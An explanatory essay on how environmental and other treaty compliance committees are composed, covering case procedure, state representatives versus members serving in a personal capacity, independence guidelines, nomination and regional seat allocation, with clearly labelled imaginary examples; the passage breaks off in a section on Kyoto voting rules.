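# Composition and Independence of Treaty Compliance Committees

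## What treaty compliance committees do

Many treaties, especially environmental ones, have a compliance committee. This is a small standing body, not a court, that examines whether the parties meet their obligations. The parties are the states and regional organisations, such as the European Union, that the treaty binds. Together they form the conference of the parties (called the meeting of the parties in some treaties), which governs the treaty and to which the committee reports. The committee looks into a party's conduct and makes a finding, which is a conclusion about whether the party has met an obligation. It then proposes or takes a response, more often help than punishment.

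Some treaties fill their compliance committees with state representatives, who act on their governments' instructions, while others appoint members in a personal capacity, who must not take instructions. How much this choice matters depends partly on the committee's tasks, which vary more from treaty to treaty than the common name suggests.

The model for most of these bodies is the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties created the committee at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). The parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste agreed on a committee in 2002. The Cartagena Protocol on biosafety followed in 2004 and the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources in 2014 (Cardesa-Salzmann, *Monitoring and compliance mechanisms*, 2017). ECOLEX's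 *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) dates the procedure for that protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for developed countries, to the Montreal climate conference at the end of 2005. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement wrote a committee into the treaty itself.

### The path of a case

Suppose Norland, an imaginary party to the Montreal Protocol, imports refrigerant gases that the treaty limits. The rules for its case are in the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1999). UNEP's Ozone Secretariat is the treaty's permanent staff.

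Every party must report its production and consumption for each year by 30 September of the following year. Norland misses the deadline, which is fairly common. According to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), 170 of the 198 parties that owed figures for 2024 reported on time, and 194 had reported by the end of October. The meeting declared the other four (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe) in non-compliance. All but Armenia had reported by the following July.

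When Norland's figures do arrive, they show consumption well above its limit. The secretariat's staff write to ask why, and Norland has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. The explanation may be a simple reporting error, as it was for Zambia, which had double-counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients. Zambia's corrected figures put it within its limit, and the committee closed the case in July 2026, as UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) records.

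If Norland does not reply, or its reply does not settle the matter, the secretariat refers the case to the committee. A case can also begin when another party submits a written complaint with supporting evidence, or when Norland itself reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. Israel reported itself in 2025 after using 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs (an older family of refrigerants) against a limit of 1.60 tonnes, with both figures weighted by the damage the chemicals do to ozone. The government blamed a wartime order that had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses.

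The committee consists of ten parties, each of which sends a representative, and normally meets twice a year. Its members read the file and can ask for more information through the secretariat. They can gather information inside Norland only if Norland invites them. A secretariat official told them in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so.

Norland may take part in the discussion if the case began with a complaint or with its own submission. It cannot take part in drafting or adopting the recommendation, even if it holds one of the ten seats. At the July 2026 meeting, the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the others discussed a list of late reporters that included those two countries.

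The members now agree on a finding and a recommendation, typically that Norland submit a plan with dated steps for getting back under its limit. Their report must reach all the parties at least six weeks before the annual meeting, where the committee's president presents the cases. Martijn Hildebrand of the Netherlands did this in Nairobi in 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 4 November 2025*, 2025).

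The meeting then decides what to do. It can provide assistance, issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, and it often combines these measures. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, used 45,975 tonnes of HFCs in 2024, measured by their warming effect, against a limit of 25,280, and proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The committee and the meeting both thought that was far too slow. In a single decision, the meeting asked for a new plan, continued international assistance and cautioned the government. By June 2026 the government had a plan that ended in 2027.

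### Three tasks for different people

Norland's case requires establishing the facts, judging whether they amount to a breach, and deciding the consequences. Treaties assign these three jobs to different people.

| Treaty | Establishing facts | Judging compliance | Deciding consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The parties report and the secretariat checks | The committee, whose draft decision goes to the meeting of the parties | The meeting of the parties |
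| Kyoto Protocol, enforcement cases | Expert review teams | The committee's enforcement branch | The enforcement branch, with a possible appeal to the conference |
| Paris Agreement | A public registry and technical expert reviews | The committee | The committee, from a list of supportive measures |

Fact-finding is often the weakest of the three. Cardesa-Salzmann calls the difficulty of checking national reports independently the Achilles heel of monitoring in most biodiversity treaties. His one outstanding exception is CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, where the non-governmental organisation TRAFFIC systematically checks what governments submit.

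Reporting under the Montreal Protocol is nearly complete, but atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, imply emissions that do not match the ones governments report. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A committee that starts from declared figures would have trouble detecting such a discrepancy, whoever its members were. The original procedure did not list fact-finding among the committee's functions. The parties added it in 1998, and a correction to the text softened it with the words "as best it can".

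The climate treaties, which share the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), give more of this work to specialists. Under the Kyoto Protocol, expert reviewers could recalculate a country's emissions inventory and recommend an adjustment, which the country could dispute, according to the committee's rules of procedure (UNFCCC, 2022). The UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* explains that under the Paris Agreement, every party's progress report goes through a technical expert review and then a discussion among the parties.

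Compliance can be easy or hard to judge. The Paris committee mostly checks whether a party has filed a required document, which takes little expertise. At its July 2026 meeting it found that 45 countries had still not submitted a national climate plan due in February 2025, and it invited the 12 that had ignored its letters to its next meeting, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Deciding whether 2035 is too late for a small island state with fast-growing tourism takes some knowledge of refrigeration and some memory of what the committee has accepted from other parties.

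A membership rule can suit one job and not help with another. Someone who recalculates an emissions inventory has to know how inventories work, and their home region matters much less than whether they are checking their own ministry's figures. A body that suspends a country's trade rights makes a political choice on behalf of every party, so regional balance is clearly useful there and scientific training much less so. A rule that keeps a party out of its own case is easy to apply in a committee of ten, but the conference of the parties includes every party by definition, even the one under review.

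Complaints about a committee's membership can easily confuse preparing the evidence with judging it. A committee of diplomats may well reach sound findings if competent engineers have prepared its file, while a committee of eminent engineers may not if all it has to read is the declaration of the state under review.

### Why states chose committees over courts

Under the Montreal procedure, states can still use the ordinary routes for settling disputes, including courts. They have mostly preferred committees, in large part because of the nature of the obligations. If a state's factories poison a river, the country downstream suffers a loss and has a reason to sue. But when a state uses too much refrigerant, the harm is spread across the whole world, so no single party has much reason to bring a case, even though each party owes the duty to all the others (an obligation *erga omnes partes*).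 Fitzmaurice, in *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024), argues that two-party litigation is poorly suited to such duties.

Most committees can hear a complaint by one party against another, yet the chapter *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* lists only twelve across all environmental treaties. Nine came under the Espoo Convention, on assessing environmental impacts across borders, and two under the Aarhus Convention, on public access to environmental information. These eleven concerned projects such as nuclear plants and canals, in which the complaining state usually had an interest of its own. The twelfth was the only one about a duty owed to the world at large. In 2006, South Africa, on behalf of a large group of developing countries, told the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee that several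 countries were late with their progress reports.

Fitzmaurice points out that breaches often result from a lack of means rather than defiance, and a judgment does little to help a government that cannot train its customs officers. A committee can look for the cause of a breach and direct money or advice to addressing it.

States also like to keep control. Unlike a court's judgments, committee findings are mostly not binding or final, and the conference, where every government has a seat, usually makes the final decision. During the Basel negotiations, Australia objected even to letting one party raise concerns about another's performance, arguing that the mechanism was meant to be consultative. One negotiator of the Paris Agreement recalled that some governments immediately rejected the same idea.

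Cardesa-Salzmann cites the lawyer Jan Klabbers's objection that a cooperative approach leaves compliance to the discretion of states and international institutions. North Korea's case is a fair test of this objection. It exceeded its HCFC commitments in 2021, 2023 and 2024 and did not answer repeated requests for an explanation. The parties cautioned it in three decisions, and in November 2025 they suspended all trade in HCFCs with it. They had never before suspended a party's rights under the Protocol, and when Fitzmaurice wrote in 2024, the trend seemed to be away from such measures.

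The suspension showed that this discretion had limits, but it may have little effect because no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. North Korea's government called the suspension unacceptable and said that UN sanctions had cut off the help it needed to comply. By July 2026 the committee was looking into an online workshop for the country's officials.

The Kyoto Protocol is the main exception to this softness. According to the UNFCCC's *The Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol*, the committee had a facilitative branch that gave advice and assistance, and an enforcement branch that itself determined the consequences for parties that missed their commitments. Fitzmaurice treats the committee as possibly the only compliance body whose decisions are formally binding, and describes the consequences of missing an emissions target as onerous. A party could appeal to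 the conference. When Croatia did, the governments at the conference ran out of time to deal with the appeal at their first attempt and asked for a UNFCCC technical paper on what law applied.

Negotiators of the Paris Agreement reversed course and barred its committee from imposing penalties of any kind. After much argument, they allowed it to issue "findings of fact" about missing documents. A reader can conclude from such a finding that the party is in breach, but the committee does not formally declare a breach. Unlike the Montreal committee, it adopts these findings itself and reports on them to the conference every year. C2ES (2026), a climate policy institute, put the committee's pending cases at roughly 59 in August 2026.

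### Independence, impartiality and expertise

Arguments about who should sit on a committee tend to use three words as if they meant the same thing.

A member is independent if no one can instruct her how to decide or reward or punish her for a decision. Independence depends on her position, so it does not vary between the cases she hears. Impartiality is the absence of bias for or against a party in a particular case, so a member may be impartial in one case but not in the next. Expertise is command of the science, technology or law that the obligation involves.

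A committee member can be independent, impartial or expert without being either of the other two. A retired judge with a secure pension, whom no government can pressure, is independent. But if she has campaigned for years against Norland's government and cannot read an emissions table, she is neither impartial nor expert. A junior diplomat who joined the environment desk last month and votes as his ministry tells him may still be impartial about Norland, if neither he nor his ministry cares how the case is decided. The chemist who runs Norland's refrigerant licensing office probably understands the file better than anyone on the committee, but she works for the government under review and would be judging her own figures.

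Treaty drafters can use terms of appointment to protect committee members' independence, but they need a duty to step aside in certain cases to protect impartiality, and nomination criteria to secure expertise. Requiring expertise can make independence harder to secure, because in a specialised field many of the people who know the subject best work for governments.

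## State representatives and members in a personal capacity

The parties to the Montreal Protocol elect ten countries to their committee at their annual meeting, and each country chooses its representative. Under the procedure, an elected government is asked to name that person within two months and to try to keep the same one for the whole two-year term, but it can send someone else. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol elected people by name. Those people serve "in their individual capacities", according to the United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the text put before the parties' first meeting. A government cannot simply replace its national if it dislikes what that person is doing.

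Several treaties fall between the two. Parties to the Basel Convention nominate people who must serve "objectively and in the best interests of the Convention", which leaves open whether they may also take instructions. UNFCCC's *Procedures and practices relating to conflict of interest* (2010), a comparison of such rules prepared for the Kyoto committee, mentions that some Basel members found it hard to represent their governments and remain objective. The parties to the London Protocol, on dumping waste at sea, chose similar wording. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol also called for objective members, but added that they serve in a personal capacity, which rules out instructions.

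| Treaty | Who holds a seat | Status of members |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A party, which sends a representative | The member is the state |
| Basel Convention | A person | Serves objectively and in the convention's best interests |
| London Protocol | A person | Serves objectively and in the interest of promoting compliance |
| Cartagena Protocol | A person | Serves objectively and in a personal capacity |
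| Kyoto Protocol | A person | Individual capacity, with recognised competence |
| Aarhus Convention | A person | Personal capacity, with high moral character and recognised competence |
| Paris Agreement | A person | Individual capacity |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | A person | Undecided |
| International Health Regulations, as amended in 2024 | Every state party | The member is the state |

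When committee members serve in a personal capacity, the drafters have to decide what qualifications they need. The Montreal procedure sets no qualifications for state representatives. Members of the Kyoto committee need recognised competence in climate change and in a relevant field such as science, economics or law, and everyone in the enforcement branch needs legal experience. The Aarhus requirements date from 2002 and appear in *Review of Compliance* (2004), a decision of the parties published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The Aarhus committee began with eight members and now has nine (Clement, *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*).

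A treaty may use state representatives in one body and individuals in another. The Montreal Protocol's parties put governments on the compliance committee but individuals on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which supplies the parties with technical analysis. Panel members may not take instructions from governments, companies or NGOs, regardless of who nominated them. However, the panel does not judge the merit or success of national plans.

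According to UNFCCC's *Membership arrangements of bodies established under the Convention* (2024), state representatives sit on the Adaptation Fund Board and the Standing Committee on Finance, while members serve in a personal capacity on the climate treaties' two compliance committees and the board of the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's carbon-offset scheme. Governments apparently want their own representatives on bodies that deal with money, but will accept members serving in a personal capacity on bodies that apply rules to particular cases. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Adaptation Committee, whose members serve in a personal capacity although it decides no cases.

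### The newest committees

The high seas biodiversity agreement, which covers marine life beyond national waters, entered into force on 17 January 2026. Article 55 creates an Implementation and Compliance Committee. The parties nominate its members and the conference elects them, with regard to qualifications, gender balance and geography. The article does not specify the capacity in which they serve. By contrast, Article 49 requires members of the agreement's scientific body to serve in an expert capacity and in the best interest of the agreement.

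The preparatory talks have not filled this gap. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates discussed members' capacity, number, eligibility, selection and replacement. Shortly before the last preparatory session, *The third BBNJ Agreement Preparatory Committee* (Cremers, Rochette and Gindt, 2026) still listed eligibility, numbers, selection and terms of office as open for all the agreement's subsidiary bodies. Delegates at an earlier session had failed to set up even an informal expert group on the agreement's data platform because they could not agree on its membership.

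The last session ended on 2 April with the disputed text still in brackets, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). The committee will have no members until the first conference of the parties acts, and the co-chairs proposed holding that conference from 11 to 22 January 2027.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations govern how countries detect and report outbreaks. In 2024 governments added Article 54 bis, which creates a States Parties Committee to help with implementation. The committee can advise and consult but cannot punish. Every state party belongs to it, and it meets at least once every two years.

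Including every government avoids disputes over whom to leave out, but a committee of that size is badly suited to reviewing one country's file. The amendments also provide for a subcommittee to give technical advice, and leave its composition to terms of reference that the full committee must adopt by consensus. The choice between state representatives and members serving in a personal capacity therefore arises again for the subcommittee.

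### The case for state representatives

Governments disagreed on this question when they designed the Kyoto committee. In 1999 the co-chairs of the working group on compliance compiled twelve submissions from governments and groups of governments. The small island states, China, the European Union and Switzerland all wanted members to serve in a personal capacity. The United States wanted party representatives on the body that would give advice, and thought the choice at least worth considering for the body that would make binding determinations. Japan left the matter open. Poland asked for both, proposing a body of "representatives of Parties" whose members would be "elected in their personal capacity". The parties eventually chose individuals serving in a personal capacity for both branches.

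The first argument for state representatives is that officials have practical knowledge. Someone who has tried to push an import quota through a customs service can judge whether a plan is realistic. The United States made a related point in its submission, that an advisory body would need enough technical expertise to assess implementation problems and promote solutions. But retired officials, and serving officials who sit in a personal capacity, have the same knowledge without being under government instructions. The government under review can also explain its own difficulties, which it knows better than any member does. Officials' knowledge is therefore a good reason to choose members with experience of government, but a rather weak reason to give the seats to governments.

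Unlike members serving in a personal capacity, representatives can also commit their governments. When a representative accepts a draft recommendation, her government has in effect accepted it too, and would find it awkward to oppose the same text at the annual meeting.

A state representative's commitment usually comes from a government other than the one that must act. Only ten of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties have seats on the committee, so a country that must close a refrigerant loophole seldom has one. If it does, it is not allowed to help draft the recommendation in its own case. The ten members can promise their own support at the meeting and, if they are donors, perhaps some assistance. Such promises are useful when the committee decides what should happen next, but they have no bearing on whether the country broke its limit.

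The last argument for state representatives is that their findings carry more political weight. A country can dismiss the opinion of ten professors more easily than a text that ten governments from different regions have already approved. The objection is that governments can lend this weight later, when the conference takes up the committee's conclusions. If governments also control the committee, they can withhold their backing before anyone has written a finding, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the treaty, such as a trade negotiation with the country under review. A conference that rejects a written finding at least has to do so in front of the other parties.

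### The case for individuals

A state representative whose government is friendly with the country under review may be instructed to treat it leniently, and her job is to follow those instructions. A member serving in a personal capacity has a duty not to follow them. The small island states wanted a Kyoto system that could resolve compliance issues "without political interference", with members acting in their personal capacities.

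Saudi Arabia doubted that members could serve in their individual capacities, writing in its submission that the idea "may more nearly reflect idealism than reality". The objection is fair, because members keep their nationality, careers and old colleagues, and a government doesn't need to instruct someone who already knows what it wants. Studies of how members vote can test whether these ties affect their decisions in practice. The rule by itself only makes it improper for a government to instruct a member and for the member to obey.

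Supporters of individual membership also expect more consistent decisions, because members who serve for several years without government instructions can interpret a rule the same way for their country's allies as for other states. When the European Union argued in 1999 that a compliance body would develop "consistent practices and an evenness of approach", it was comparing a standing body with one that governments would assemble for each dispute. Long service and good records can also make a committee of state representatives consistent.

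The opinions of members serving in a personal capacity may be less predictable than those of state representatives, since no ministry has edited them. In October 2018, while the UN Human Rights Committee was adopting its guidance on the right to life, its chair, the former Egyptian ambassador Ahmed Fathalla, spoke publicly against abortion. Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts* notes that his remarks contradicted parts of the guidance.

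The clearest advantage of members serving in a personal capacity seems to be that they have little to bargain with. A state representative can accept softer wording on one country's breach in return for a favour elsewhere, because a government has interests in dozens of negotiations at once.

Governments can still trade votes when they elect the members. TB-Net (2017), a network of NGOs that work with the UN's human rights committees, recorded that at a 2017 event on elections to those committees, Ibrahim Salama called the exchange of votes between states "horse trading" and a serious issue. Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, accepts that countries trade votes on a wide range of issues, including the election of judges, but argues that the available evidence does not justify measures to stop the practice.

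A traded vote can put a good candidate on a committee, but merit may not have decided who got the seat. However, governments make these trades before anyone knows which cases will arise, so a state that helps to elect a sympathetic lawyer gains a much less certain benefit than one that can bargain to remove a sentence from a finding.

The case for members serving in a personal capacity is therefore stronger when the committee's job is to make findings. State representatives are more useful once the breach is clear and the question is what governments will do about it. But the advantages of personal-capacity members all depend on their independence from the governments that chose them, which a provision in the founding text cannot guarantee.

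### The Addis Ababa guidelines

The UN's ten human rights treaty bodies are committees of experts who serve in a personal capacity and monitor how states carry out treaties on matters such as torture, racial discrimination and children's rights. In June 2012 their chairs met in Addis Ababa and endorsed the United Nations' *Guidelines on the independence and impartiality of members* (2012), usually called the Addis Ababa guidelines. These are the fullest standard available for a committee of this type.

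Under the guidelines, members must be independent and must appear so to a reasonable observer. Nobody may remove them during their terms unless the treaty provides for it. They may not be under anyone's direction or pressure, and they may not seek or accept instructions, so they are accountable only to their conscience and their committee. They also may not take part in cases about their own countries.

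Paragraph 12 goes further than most treaties that use the phrase "personal capacity". It treats a member's affiliation with the executive branch of a state as compromising in itself, because such an affiliation is political. Members should therefore avoid any post or activity that a reasonable observer would think incompatible with the duties of an independent expert. Other paragraphs cover members who act as consultants or lawyers for a state, and members who hold decision-making positions in companies, NGOs, universities or state-related organisations.

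Some committees already had their own rules. The Human Rights Committee, for example, asked its members to stay out of any political body of the UN or another intergovernmental organisation concerned with human rights, according to the United Nations' *Background information on enhancing and strengthening the expertise and independence* (2012), which UN staff prepared for the Addis Ababa meeting.

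The weakness of the guidelines is that they address members and committees, not the states that choose the members. Each member is responsible in the first instance for following the guidelines herself. The chair can remind her of them, and the committee can take whatever measures it considers necessary. The guidelines do not forbid a government from nominating a serving ambassador, or other governments from electing him. The chairs could not have imposed such a ban, because the treaties give states the power to elect members. The chairs could only recommend that each committee write the guidelines into its rules of procedure.

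### Nomination and election

Only governments, or regional groups of governments, can usually nominate candidates. Under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, candidates need a nomination from their regional group or from another recognised group, such as the small island states. If a group nominates only as many candidates as it has seats, the conference has no alternatives to choose from, so the group effectively decides who serves.

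The Aarhus parties allow NGOs that promote environmental protection to nominate candidates on the same terms as governments. Each nomination must reach the secretariat at least twelve weeks before the meeting, with a CV of no more than 600 words, and the secretariat circulates all nominations. The parties then elect the members by consensus or, if that fails, by secret ballot. The secret ballot makes it harder for a government to check that its partners voted as agreed.

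In July 2021 a coalition that included the European Environmental Bureau and Germany's Independent Institute for Environmental Issues (UfU) used its right to nominate candidates to the Aarhus Committee and put forward the law professor Thomas Schomerus. UfU congratulated him as a long-standing partner and co-author in *Nomination of Prof. Dr. Thomas Schomerus to serve the Aarhus Committee* (2021).

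No government nominated the candidate, but he has ties to the organisations that did. Members of the public, including NGOs, can bring complaints to the Aarhus committee, so a nominating organisation could appear before its own nominee. Governments also still decide who is elected, because only they vote.

Some governments did not want to repeat this arrangement for the convention's protocol on pollution registers. One option in the draft rules for the protocol's committee limited NGOs to proposing names for governments to consider (UNECE, 2006).

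How each country selects its candidates also matters. According to Maastricht University's article, the United Kingdom advertises its nominations for the human rights committees in major newspapers, while other governments are less open about how they choose, and some pick people close to them. Outsiders can only push for more openness. Before the 2026 elections to the Human Rights Committee, NGOs held a public dialogue with candidates, described in *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* by GQUAL, a campaign for gender balance in international bodies.

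The best evidence on what such elections produce is Carraro's (2019) *Electing the Experts*, which examined the formal and informal ways people are selected for the human rights committees and assessed the committees' expertise and independence. It draws on an original survey and 40 semi-structured interviews. Carraro found that the elections were highly political and involved bargaining between states, and that opinions of individual members varied widely. Yet she found the committees' overall level of independent expertise surprisingly high, and most of those involved considered it satisfactory.

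She explains that the committees decide by consensus, so a member who wants to protect an ally or press a private cause has to persuade the others, and the group filters out most of what is not objective. She suggests that this probably happened with Fathalla, whose views on abortion did not make it into the committee's text. A committee can therefore be more independent than some of its members.

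This evidence is limited because a survey and interviews measure what people think of a committee. People who work with a committee have some reason to think well of it, but they are also better placed than anyone else to notice a member who reads out a ministry's talking points. The filter works only if most members are sound. Consensus gives a biased member a reason to moderate her proposals, but it also lets her block a finding. Carraro also found that visible differences between members damage the whole group's credibility, and that academics seem more objective than members with closer ties to government. A weak appointment can therefore harm a committee's credibility even if the filter protects the text.

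### Jobs, terms and removal

Neither the Aarhus decision nor the Kyoto procedure provides for a salary. Members therefore need another source of income, and many receive theirs from a government.

The UN paper for the Addis Ababa meeting classified all 171 members of the human rights committees in 2012 by occupation. Academics were the largest group, with 49. Serving diplomats and government officials came next, with 31, or 18.1 per cent, and another 11 members had retired from such posts. The share of serving diplomats and officials varied widely between committees. They held only one of the 18 seats on the committee on disability rights, compared with 8 of the 14 on the committee for migrant workers.

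Later figures look worse, although they measure something broader. Geneva Academy's *New Paper Examines the Diversity in Membership* reports that on average 44 per cent of members had professional experience in the executive branch of their state, which includes people who have since left it. On the migrant workers committee, more than 80 per cent were government representatives. All of these people sat in a personal capacity. Carraro's filter could do little in a committee where most members are officials, unless their governments want different things.

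A long term of office should help members stay independent, because it delays when they need anyone's favour. Members serve for three years on the Paris committee and four on the Kyoto committee. Aarhus members serve for six years or more, because their term runs from one ordinary meeting of the parties to the second one after that, and the meetings are three or four years apart.

The prospect of re-election can weaken a member's independence. A Paris member who wants a second term needs her group to nominate her again, so the governments whose compliance she examines can reward her. All three treaties limit this incentive by allowing only two full terms in a row, although the Aarhus parties can make exceptions and a Kyoto member whose term ends can stand as an alternate member. Governments could remove the incentive by allowing only a single term. They already bar representatives on the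 climate convention's working group on local communities and indigenous peoples from serving two terms in a row.

A government can still nominate members who serve in a personal capacity for other posts. One member of the Aarhus committee withdrew from a case about Georgia after the Georgian government proposed him for the committee on pollution registers. Nothing suggests that the nomination was meant to influence him, but he thought it better not to take part.

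Removal is the most direct form of control over committee members, and those who serve in a personal capacity are better protected from it than state representatives. A government on the Montreal committee can replace its representative in the middle of a case. If a member of the Aarhus committee can no longer serve, the bureau (a small group of officers whom the parties elect) needs the committee's approval to appoint a successor for the rest of the term. Members of the Paris and Kyoto committees stay in office until the parties elect their successors, so a group of states cannot remove a member by failing to agree on a replacement.

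These rules protect a member's seat on the committee but not her job at home. A government that employs her can still post her abroad, pass her over for promotion or refuse her leave to attend meetings.

### A ministry official with a personal seat

Vera Holm, an imaginary official, is deputy head of the climate department in Westmark's environment ministry. Her minister proposed her, her regional group nominated her, and the conference of the parties elected her to a committee like the one under the Paris Agreement. She serves for three years in a personal capacity and hopes for a second term. She is very good at the work, having prepared Westmark's climate reports for a decade.

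Norland, Westmark's neighbour, has missed a reporting deadline, and the committee has to decide whether to accept its explanation. Westmark's ministry is negotiating a shared power line with Norland and would prefer to avoid friction this year. Nobody calls Holm about the case, but she knows about the negotiations from the briefing papers she reads for her job.

None of the usual rules covers Holm's situation. The ban on instructions does not apply, because no one has instructed her. A rule that kept her out of Westmark's cases would not help, because this case concerns Norland. Her seat is secure until the end of her term, but her next promotion depends on the minister. She is an expert, and she may well be impartial if she does not personally care about the power line, but she is not independent.

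She would probably fail the Addis Ababa standard as well. A defender could argue that paragraph 12 concerns the political nature of a member's affiliation with the executive, and that compiling emissions tables is less political than serving as an ambassador or a minister. But the guidelines do not exempt government posts below a certain rank. A reasonable observer who knew about the power line would surely have doubts about a deputy head of department, though perhaps not about a statistician in the same building.

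Governments do nominate people in Holm's position. One candidate for the Human Rights Committee headed the human rights department in a justice ministry. He was also his government's co-agent before the European Court of Human Rights, where agents represent the state against people who accuse it of violations. His CV, which the United Nations circulated to the voting states, listed both jobs as ongoing.

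Holm's position still differs from that of a state representative. If her minister called, she could refuse the request and point to the rule, and the minister would be the one behaving improperly, whereas a representative who refused would be failing to do her job. Westmark also cannot replace Holm with someone more obliging partway through the case. Serving in a personal capacity gives an honest official some protection, but it does little about one who is eager to please.

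Barring all serving officials, the obvious remedy, would deprive a climate committee of more expertise than it would a human rights committee, which can draw on universities, courts and the bar. In a small country, the only people who have ever compiled an emissions inventory may work for the government. A ban would also leave eligible an academic who lives on the ministry's consultancy contracts, and whose position is not very different from Holm's.

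Less drastic measures would deal with much of the problem. The ministry could put Holm on leave for her term and guarantee her a post when she returns, or at least move her away from international negotiations. A single, longer term would mean she never needed a second nomination.

The value of these measures depends on what the committee is deciding. Holm could hardly favour Norland on whether its report arrived on time, because colleagues would notice at once. But a member's slight bias towards a neighbouring state would be very hard to detect when the committee weighs an excuse or a timetable.

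## Regional seats and voting rules

Vera Holm needed a nomination from her regional group to join her committee. The UN's five regional groups are Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and Others, which includes Canada and Australia. Most treaties divide committee seats among these groups in some way. The climate treaties also reserve seats for certain kinds of country, such as small island states. The Kyoto Protocol further distinguishes between Annex I parties, which are the developed and formerly communist states listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention, and non-Annex I parties, which are all the others.

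| Treaty | Seats | How the parties share them | What the formula balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 10 in each branch | One for each regional group, one for small island states, two for Annex I parties, two for non-Annex I parties | Geography, vulnerability and type of obligation |
| Paris Agreement | 12 | Two for each regional group, one for small island states, one for the least developed countries | Geography, vulnerability and wealth |
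| Basel Convention | 15 | Equitable representation of the five groups | Geography |
| Cartagena Protocol | 15 | Three for each regional group | Geography |
| Montreal Protocol | 10 | Equitable geographical distribution, in practice two for each group | Geography |
| Aarhus Convention | 9 | No fixed shares, but no two members from the same state | Experience and, loosely, geography |

The Basel, Cartagena and Montreal formulas allocate seats by region without regard to wealth, so Japan and Bangladesh, which are in the same regional group, compete for the same seats. Because each group gets an equal share and Eastern Europe has 23 states to Africa's 54, an Eastern European government can expect a seat more than twice as often as an African one.

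The Kyoto seat formula distinguishes between Annex I parties, the only ones that had emissions targets, and all other parties. Under the procedure the UNFCCC published, the enforcement branch could rule only on Annex I parties. These parties have two reserved seats and normally also fill the Western European and Eastern European seats, so the branch usually has four members from Annex I parties and six from the rest.

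Every party to the Paris Agreement must submit a climate plan, so its negotiators had less reason to separate the two lists. They gave a seat to the least developed countries instead, according to UNFCCC's *Membership arrangements of bodies established under the Convention, the Kyoto Protocol* (2024). These categories can be loose. UNFCCC's *Membership Chart for bodies under the Convention, the Kyoto Protocol* (2025) lists Diane Tan of Singapore as the member for the small island states in July 2025. Singapore is low-lying and vulnerable to rising seas, but it is also one of the richest countries in the world.

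### Individuals chosen by region

Allocating seats by region makes obvious sense under the Montreal Protocol, where governments hold the seats. It is harder to explain under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Committee members there serve as individuals and may not take instructions, so it is not clear why their region should matter.

One argument for regional seats is that a mixed committee knows more. Lawyers from different legal traditions read a text differently, and someone who has worked in a ministry with three staff will understand why such a ministry files late. But region is only a rough guide to this knowledge. An Irish engineer who has spent ten years in Malawi may know more about a struggling ministry there than a lawyer from Singapore does. The Aarhus parties address experience more directly by asking governments to consider its diversity when they elect committee members.

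Regional shares may also make findings easier to accept. A government that receives an unwelcome finding can't easily dismiss the committee as outsiders if someone from its own region took part. That member can explain the decision to governments in the region, even if she voted against them.

The shares also prevent any one bloc from controlling the committee and using it to find against outsiders and excuse its friends. But a committee needs this protection only if its members tend to side with their region, so governments that insist on it imply some doubt that members really serve in a personal capacity.

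Glenn Wiser, of the Center for International Environmental Law, observed the Kyoto negotiations and reported on the compliance rules to a coalition of climate NGOs. In *Report to CAN on Compliance Section of Marrakech Accords*, Wiser (2001) noted that most parties believed members might decide cases in the interests of their home countries or regions, and he gave this as the reason composition had mattered throughout the talks. His account is evidence of what governments expected. Voting records can help to settle whether members actually favour their own states.

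Governments initially disagreed widely about how to allocate seats. A 2000 draft of the procedure that ECOLEX lists still contained rival options in square brackets. One option divided the seats among the regions, while another gave Annex I parties seven of the ten seats in the facilitative branch. For the enforcement branch, then planned to have only five members, an option gave Annex I parties four seats or all five.

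According to Wiser, members of the Umbrella Group, a negotiating alliance that included Japan, Canada, Russia and Australia, insisted on an outright Annex I majority in the enforcement branch because only Annex I parties would face its proceedings. The argument has some force, since members from countries without targets could be as strict as they liked without consequences for their own governments. But an Annex I majority would have given the countries under review control of the branch, and other countries also had a stake in whether Annex I emissions fell.

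The developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77 (G77) and China, won regional shares of the seats in both branches at Bonn in July 2001. Wiser calls this a dramatic victory but adds that it made some Umbrella Group members more reluctant to accept any mandatory compliance system.

A government can reasonably want regional shares of seats without assuming that any particular member will be biased. It doesn't know in advance who will be, and the shares limit the damage if some are. But expecting bias may cause it, because a regional group that thinks of a seat as its own has good reason to nominate someone who will protect the group's interests.

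### Three-quarters and the double majority

Members of the Kyoto committee must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt a decision by a three-quarters majority of the members "present and voting". At least three-quarters of all members must be present, so a branch of ten has a quorum of eight. Only members who vote yes or no count as voting, so an abstaining member counts toward the quorum but is excluded when the majority is calculated.

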